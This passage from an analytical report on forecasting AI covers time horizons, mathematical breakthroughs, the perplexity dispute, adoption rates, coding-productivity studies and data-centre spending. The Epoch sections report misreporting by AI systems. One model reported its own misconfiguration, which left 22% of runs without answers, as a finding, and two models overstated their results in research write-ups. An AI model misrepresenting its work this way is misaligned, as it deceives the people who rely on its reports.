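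There is also reason to think that fast growth could last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, improved little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but has improved a lot since GPT-5.3. Pretraining gains may therefore be arriving just as the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out.

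AI could also speed up AI research, and a spurt caused this way might sustain itself. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders will find this hard to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. That is a reasonable motive, but readers still can't check the evidence, much as outsiders couldn't check UUNET's traffic, with the important difference that METR's staff saw the data.

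One graph that Anthropic allowed METR to publish shows the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal capability index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted it with several sets of trend lines and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits well. METR had argued against explaining the scores by a jump alone. There are so few models since the jump that the scores could reflect a one-off gain, a lasting acceleration or both.

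More months of the same series won't quickly show whether the recent growth in time horizons is a spurt or a new rate. Farmer and Lafond's error formula, applied to yearly data, needs more than three yearly changes to give a finite answer, and METR's January estimates had fewer than three for the period since 2023. The most useful data would be horizons on an unchanged set of tasks, with measured human times for the long ones, and the share of compute each company spends on reinforcement learning. The recent rate would be a spurt if growth slowed once that share levelled off, and a new rate if horizons kept doubling every three or four months for a couple of years afterwards.

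METR's recent results don't yet show a slowdown. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it roughly on trend, though the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its ability. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a longer METR update from the same month, added much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

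### Where forecasters were too low

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts.

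Her two guesses differ mostly in the data window she used. From 4.9 hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives 20 hours at the end of 2026, 131 days gives 41 hours, and 89 days gives 112 hours. In January she had started from the long-run rate and added a little in case growth had sped up. A careful forecaster would have treated Internet traffic the same way in 1997, and the method would have worked well.

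Forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' strong records didn't make them more accurate on this question, perhaps because they base their predictions on how slowly the world usually changes.

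Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers have been unstable. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey a year later, the date was 2047. Users of a forecast that can move by 13 years after one year's news should allow for an error at least that large.

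### Proofs of open conjectures

AI's mathematical results in 2026 went far beyond school competitions. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

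In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a version of the proof that a computer has checked line by line. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November a start-up using an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month.

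Time horizons gave little warning of this. To measure them, METR needs to know how long tasks take people, and nobody could say how long an unsolved problem would take. Suppose a conjecture would take a mathematician 2,000 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon and the same β as GPT-5 would have about a 1.5% chance of proving it, so a company that tried 200 such problems would expect about three proofs. Models can work on many problems at once and people can check a finished proof, so even a low success rate can produce famous results.

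A list of solved conjectures does not show how often the models succeed, because it leaves out the problems they tried and failed to solve, just as a list of famous bad forecasts leaves out the good ones. It does show that these systems can produce new mathematics of the highest importance, which very few forecasters expected by 2026.

### Where forecasters were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an extremely fast rise in AI capability. One of its early forecasts was that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of August 2025. In tdo's thread, Aaron Staley noted that the best score that month was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. Scores had therefore risen about half as much as forecast.

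Another commenter in the thread compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the steepest of the scenario's curves, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. Matching that curve would have required a nearly tenfold improvement in under five months. The forecast was too high on this measure, but the scenario would have prepared readers better for the following year than the 2022 tournament would have.

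The largest errors appear when people apply these curves to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's series for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve gave horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. In another of Naam's comparisons, an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

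Naam answers several objections, including the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Another objection, which could matter a lot, is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If 10% are impossible, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, that shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.3. If 18% are impossible, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 17. The 80% horizon on messy work therefore depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, and a 50% horizon would make a fairer comparison. But real requests include confused and impossible ones, and a company that wants to hand work to a model has to cope with them.

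Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on tasks with checkable answers and overestimate how far those gains would carry over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, because a company can reward a model automatically only when a program can check whether the model succeeded.

### Benchmarks and real work

The fourth test is to identify which conversions a forecast assumes, and a forecast based on benchmarks assumes that good scores turn into good work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked this assumption on its own staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models in October, met 65% of the requirements on average.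 Hong and colleagues still counted all of these tasks as failures, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

Some of the errors were ones that benchmarks rarely catch. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one.

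A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie for first place on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who knew only the index would have expected them to do equally well. Models also tended to stick with their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better work by people.

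A model that scores 82% can be further from automating the work than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, only 14% of its attempts will meet all ten. For half of them to pass, it would need a 93% chance on each requirement. Real requirements aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a steady rise in scores could bring a sudden rise in usable work. This has already happened once at Epoch, which dropped a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

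Forecasts of accelerating progress depend most on AI's ability to do research, because they assume that AI can improve AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested this ability by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had prior exposure to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

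METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

These failures may not be a lasting limit. In February, when an Epoch researcher first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. The models that failed to invent a training method were a generation older than those Anthropic and OpenAI sell now. The proofs also required invention, and differ mainly in that a mathematician or a computer can verify them with certainty. Forecasting AI research ability therefore requires a separate series of measurements on open-ended tasks, which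 has barely begun.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different unit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. The model reads a text in fragments, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the fragments that actually came next, its loss is

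L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on this and other measures, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

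Perplexity has some advantages over time horizons. It needs no human timings, it can't run out of hard tasks as METR's collection did, and it changes smoothly. It also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it is an excellent research tool. But he replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that it is a weak basis for a limit, mainly because it misses anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

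His figures for four OpenAI models show this. The last column gives the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored lower than o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Someone who had forecast AI progress from OpenAI models' loss alone would have seen almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while METR's estimate of the time horizon rose 61-fold.

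Kaplan also objected that a company can shift its loss by changing its mix of training data or the format of the test, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress such a limit would still allow. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with an interval of 35 to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave like these, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a strict limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

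Outsiders can't directly compare the companies' loss figures either, because each company measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the curves are comparable, and OpenAI's may be inaccurate. Its set of test code is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase describes as possible but doubtful.

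The fifth test also applies, because both companies have an interest in how this dispute is resolved. A limit on loss would most disadvantage whichever company gains more from pretraining, and a limit on an index of capabilities would favour whoever designed the index. Kaplan suggests combining several measures and placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would help with the problem that let UUNET's figure last so long, because people without shares to sell could check the numbers.

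Even an accurate measure of loss is difficult to convert into a forecast of capabilities. Loss is probably the easiest of these quantities to predict, and companies already use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But when OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster in 2023 could have correctly predicted a loss of 0.76 without any idea that a model at that level would prove famous conjectures.

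## How fast AI capability turns into use and output

How capable AI models are, how many people use them, how much they use them, and how much more those people produce are four separate quantities, and a correct forecast of the first is not enough to predict the other three. Many forecasts merge them, much as people in the telecom boom confused capacity with traffic.

Benchmarks and time horizons measure capability. Companies count users by the week or the month, and usually measure the amount of use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Output is the hardest to measure, but in software researchers can at least count finished products. The table gives one example of each quantity. The two middle rows use Google's figures, as collected in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), and the last row comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer,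 Musolff and Yang, 2026).

| Quantity | Example | Change | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Time horizon of Anthropic's leading model | 1 hour to about 12 hours, February 2025 to February 2026 | 12 |
| Users | Monthly users of Gemini, Google's chatbot app | 650 million to 1 billion, in the year to October 2026 | 1.5 |
| Amount of use | Tokens a minute that Google's models process for other companies' software | 7 billion to nearly 32 billion, over the same year | 4.6 |
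| Output | Software releases by programmers who adopted AI tools | 30% more, about half a year after adoption | 1.3 |

The rows cover different people and periods, so nobody can combine them into a single rate. But a forecaster who used the first row to predict the last would have been badly wrong.

AI use can also keep growing after the number of users reaches its ceiling. Gemini gained only about 5% more users in the three months to October, while Google's token count rose 40%. If tokens kept growing 4.6-fold a year for five years, Google's models would process about 8,000 a minute for every person on Earth, day and night, which is roughly 20 times as fast as people read. This is possible, but software would have to read nearly all of the tokens without a person looking at them.

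### How quickly people took up AI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion users in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り*, its summary of a developer conference. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese press report on the event, gives the same number as weekly users. Google counts anyone who opens Gemini in a month, so the two companies' totals are not directly comparable. Rijo cites the research firm Comscore's estimate of actual use, in which ChatGPT received 50% of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026 and Gemini received 30%.

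OpenAI's own forecast for ChatGPT's growth was too high. The Information reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date. Growth was still fast. According to CTV News, OpenAI passed a billion users less than four years after launching ChatGPT.

Mobile phones spread far more slowly than generative AI. The *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, found that 17% of American adults used generative AI every day in July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. In the mid-1990s, 17% of adults was about 33 million people. The United States reached that many mobile subscribers between June 1993 and June 1997, so phones took ten to fourteen years from their commercial launch to reach the same share. This comparison understates the gap, because it counts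 every mobile subscriber as a daily user.

The Internet is a closer match. By April 1998, three years after the government backbone closed, about 23% of Americans were online. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) describes a survey in which about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs three years after ChatGPT's launch. In a Federal Reserve survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), the share was only one in four. Workers are probably more likely than the whole population to use either technology, so comparing workers' AI use with all Americans' Internet use makes AI adoption look relatively faster. An earlier starting date for the Internet would make its adoption look slower.

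AI had a large advantage over both, since people could use ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned. In 1995 many households had to buy a computer and a modem before they could go online. The web browser also needed no new equipment once people had a connection, and it took over in under two years. ChatGPT therefore spread quickly largely because of earlier investment in networks and devices, so its speed is weak evidence that businesses will reorganise equally fast.

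### How many businesses use AI

Survey estimates of business AI use range from about 18% to 78%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17 to 20% of American firms were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, summarised in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, put the figure at 69%. Another survey of American executives put it at 78% when weighted by employment.

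Firm size explains only part of the gap between the 18% and the 78%. TechInformed attributes the gap to large firms, which adopt earlier and employ far more people. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 26.6% of employment. When Census Bureau researchers weighted their data by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the share rose from 18% to only 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two figures. The rest probably comes from whom the surveys asked and how they worded the question.

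A change in a survey's wording can also look like growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and has since asked about "any of its business functions". Anyone who joins the two series will mistake the effect of the wider question for extra adoption. Under the old question, adoption grew 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen.

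The same survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, so their forecasts can be compared with later use. Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as expected. According to TechInformed, in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

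The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions of their AI use were off by an average of under 2 percentage points. Even an error that small can be large relative to actual use. Only about 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025, so an error of 2 points would have been more than a fifth of that share. Still, firms seem to have become better at predicting their own adoption as AI became familiar, which fits the telecom record for established services.

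### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

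To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a baseline. Output rose about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so this comparison cannot show whether AI caused it. AI could therefore have multiplied the company's total output by anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09. Two other statistical methods gave smaller gains, one of which was not statistically significant.

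Developers don't seem to have met their managers' target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. But these figures don't measure what the extra code was worth to customers. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

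The study also separates use from output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If the company had expected output to rise in proportion to its spending on tokens, it would have forecast about twelve times as many pull requests as it got.

### Where the gain was lost

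Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 programmers who share code publicly on GitHub. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. A programmer from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many programmers were using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for two kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, and interactive agents, which write and edit whole files under supervision.

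| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% |

The study's best-known figures, a 180% rise in coding activity and a 30% rise in releases, are sums of separate estimates. The 180% is the sum of the gains in commits from autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unattended. The 30% includes only the first two, because the unattended agents could not publish releases themselves. The average for interactive agents also combines very different results. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents published almost no more than before.

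The largest drop comes right after the code is written. Some of what is lost there was never a real gain, because AI agents tend to write wordier code. The later losses are harder to dismiss, because somebody still has to check the changes, combine them and decide that the product is ready.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier work grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

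(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

using the values that best fit the autocomplete figures. As *A* becomes infinitely large, this approaches 1.59. Unlimited free code would therefore raise the number of files by only 59%. Applying the formula to each of the remaining four steps leaves a gain of just 9% in releases.

Interactive agents did about twice as well as that limit, which suggests that they also help with later stages. The limit is rough because the model assumes that every stage works the same way and that programmers don't move their spare time to the bottleneck, though many presumably would.

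He and colleagues observed one such bottleneck. Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

Neither study assigned AI tools at random, and programmers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker raised them by 23%, far less than the 109% for interactive agents. Their data also cover only public projects, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

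Randomised trials avoid the problem of timing. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials with 4,867 developers and found that autocomplete raised completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 46%. But these trials tested an early tool, and they measured completed tasks rather than finished products. In another trial, cited by He and colleagues, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025.

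### Will AI spread slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies first have to turn new methods into useful products. People then have to adopt the products and organisations have to change how they work, and better models do little to speed up either step. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because testing and regulation take time.

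People who expect faster change reply that AI can help companies adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, teach employees to use it and check other agents' work. Once one agent can do a job, the company can run thousands of copies without training each one as it would a new employee. If they are right, better models will shorten the later steps as well.

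The switch to automated review is good evidence for the reply, because in less than a year the company gave machines much of the review work that had been a human bottleneck. It does not prove that the machines review as well as people did. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, but He and colleagues could not measure hidden defects or whether the code had become harder to maintain.

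The two programming studies disagree about whether people need long practice before AI raises their output. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used AI more, and that users gained no more than non-users after new models came out. This suggests people need time to learn, which favours slow diffusion. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest Claude Code users and found that their gains shrank at first, then rose sharply when the much stronger Opus 4.5 arrived. This suggests better models can raise output without years of practice.

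The second finding is somewhat more convincing on this point. Steady learning would not explain why the gains first fell and then jumped. However, the study included only 36 developers working without AI after the last model release it covered, and its method could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once. The early Claude Code users were also probably unusually skilled, so other people may need longer.

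So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the economy-wide evidence better. *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten executives in the four-country survey saw little effect on productivity or employment. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* reports that American finance chiefs credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The two findings are compatible, because the average would be 1.8% if one firm in ten gained 18% and the rest gained nothing. But both surveys rely on executives' estimates, and the four-country survey ended in January 2026, before the large advances in capability later that year.

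Faster production may also run into a shortage of customers. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet a month's new apps in 2025 got about as many total ratings in their first three months as a month's new apps in 2024, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Perhaps the additional apps were poor, which better AI could fix. Or people may not have had time to find and try so many new apps, and AI agents that write software faster would not give them more time.

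## Forecasts of AI computing demand and investment

Companies are building data centres because they expect AI use to keep growing quickly and customers to pay for it. In October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their combined capital expenditure that year to be $720 to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had expected about $640 billion. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business spending on computers, telecom equipment and data centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, roughly double its average from 2009 to 2024.

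### How much companies plan to spend

Published forecasts cover different companies and different kinds of spending. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts the capital expenditure of nine cloud companies, which run large data centres and mostly rent out computing power. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists them as the four above, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The bank Morgan Stanley's forecast covers eight companies, although the headline of Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) attributes all the spending to four. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts only what buyers pay for accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. Its figures appear in EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to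 $923 Billion* (2026) and 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026).

| Forecast and date | What it counts | 2026 ($bn) | 2027 ($bn) | 2028 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own guidance, October | Capital expenditure of four US companies | 720 to 740 | | |
| TrendForce, 14 October | Capital expenditure of nine cloud companies | 957 | over 1,500 | |
| Morgan Stanley, 8 November | Capital expenditure of eight companies | | 1,641 | 1,760 |
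| SemiAnalysis, 13 November | Worldwide spending on AI accelerators | | 627 | 758 |

The four companies' spending guidance for 2026 is almost certain to be about right. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, including $210 billion in the third quarter, and needed another $205 to $225 billion in the fourth to meet the guidance. But companies control their own spending, so an accurate forecast is not evidence of future customer demand.

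The forecasts for later years differ more. TrendForce expects spending to rise 60% in 2027, after more than doubling in 2026. Morgan Stanley was telling clients to buy AI shares, but its forecast, which it left unchanged after the US elections in November, implies growth of only 7% in 2028.

### Higher spending and more computing power

TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds nearly $100 billion. Much of that increase may not buy any more computing power. TrendForce attributes the higher forecast to more expensive servers, shortages of components (especially memory) and advance payments that some suppliers want before they will guarantee deliveries.

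Its figures for AI servers let us separate volume from price. It expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, a factor of 1.92, while shipments rise by almost 36%. Average revenue per server must therefore rise by about 41% (1.92 ÷ 1.36 = 1.41), which accounts for slightly more than half of the growth. Part of that increase pays for better machines, since the newest systems fill a whole rack and do far more work than an older server. The rest is inflation, but the published figures don't show how large each part is.

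Price also explains much of the largest recent cut. On 13 November, 11 days after its previous release, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of accelerator spending by 28% for 2028 and by 40%, to $923 billion, for 2030. The earlier forecasts must have been about $1.05 trillion for 2028 and $1.54 trillion for 2030. The cuts total about $1.6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. SemiAnalysis attributed them mainly to slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies in the third quarter and tighter financing for projects without a large cloud company behind them. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres mattered less. According to 456X Semi-AI, most of the cut comes from lower chip prices, and the expected volume of chips fell much less.

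Investors had already become nervous. Shares in data centre companies fell sharply in October after a downgrade by Barclays and a warning from the research firm Gartner, according to Kobie's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026). *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (阿尔法工场, 2026) reports that an index of American chip shares fell 12.2% in one day on 5 November. Spending was at a record, but three large cloud companies had spent less in the third quarter than the market expected, according to JPMorgan Private Bank, which the same article cites.

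### Evidence that customers want the capacity

Chip rental prices are probably the best evidence of demand, because customers have paid them. At CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50% in one quarter, according to Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. Prices would not normally rise in a market with too much capacity. During the fibre glut, bandwidth prices fell by about 70% a year.

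Oracle also reported 97.9% usage of its AI chips. That number probably counts chips that customers have rented, in which case it doesn't show how much customers use them. If a company rented 1,000 chips as a precaution and left half idle, all 1,000 would still count as used by that measure.

Some claims about demand are much weaker. The television host Jim Cramer reported that CoreWeave's chief executive had told him the company was "10 times oversubscribed for 2027". CoreWeave expects about $13 billion of revenue in 2026. Even if it had no more to sell in 2027 than in 2026, demand for ten times that amount would be worth about $130 billion a year, nearly twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Perhaps many customers are asking several suppliers for the same capacity. If a company needs 1,000 chips and asks ten suppliers for 1,000 each, the suppliers together receive requests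 for ten times what it needs. Carriers in the 1990s made a similar mistake when each planned to win the same customers.

Order backlogs are stronger evidence because customers have signed contracts. CoreWeave's backlog of $132.5 billion is about ten times its expected 2026 revenue. Oracle's backlog of $664 billion is over seven times its expected revenue for financial year 2027. Dell had $95 billion of unfilled AI orders in July, nearly six times its AI server revenue for that quarter.

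Adding these backlogs together can count the same customer's demand more than once. Suppose an AI company promises a cloud company $10 billion, the cloud company orders $6 billion of servers, and the server maker orders $4 billion of chips. The three backlogs total $20 billion, but all of it depends on the AI company being able to pay its $10 billion.

### Testing a claim about tokens

Google processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for other companies, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month. Rijo reports quarterly growth of 40%, a rate that doubles the total about every six months. If Google's technology didn't improve, the capacity it needs to process these tokens would double just as often. The five tests for a growth forecast help show how far to rely on this number.

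Google defines its token count clearly enough, but it does the counting itself, and the computing work per token varies. A large model does more calculation per token than a small one. An agent may also reread the same instructions at every step of a task, which adds many tokens but relatively little new computing work.

The data may also cover only a period of unusually fast growth. Tokens grew 4.6-fold over the year, or about 46% a quarter, so growth of 40% is already slightly slower than that. Thompson (2026) notes in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* that the new agents that drove much of the demand for AI came out in late 2025. Nearly the whole year of data therefore falls in the period when customers were first adopting them.

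If growth continued at 40% a quarter until the end of 2030, 17 quarters later, the monthly total would be

1.4 quadrillion × 1.4^17 ≈ 430 quadrillion tokens,

roughly 305 times as many as now. Suppose Google doubled the number of servers doing this work every year. It would have 19 times as many by then, and each would have to process 16 times as many tokens as today. That is a lot, but it isn't impossible. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cheap to run within a year. The calculation therefore can't rule out the growth in tokens, but it does show why token growth is a poor forecast of demand for servers. If servers did become 16 times as productive, a planner who assumed that servers had to grow as fast as tokens would order 16 times too many.

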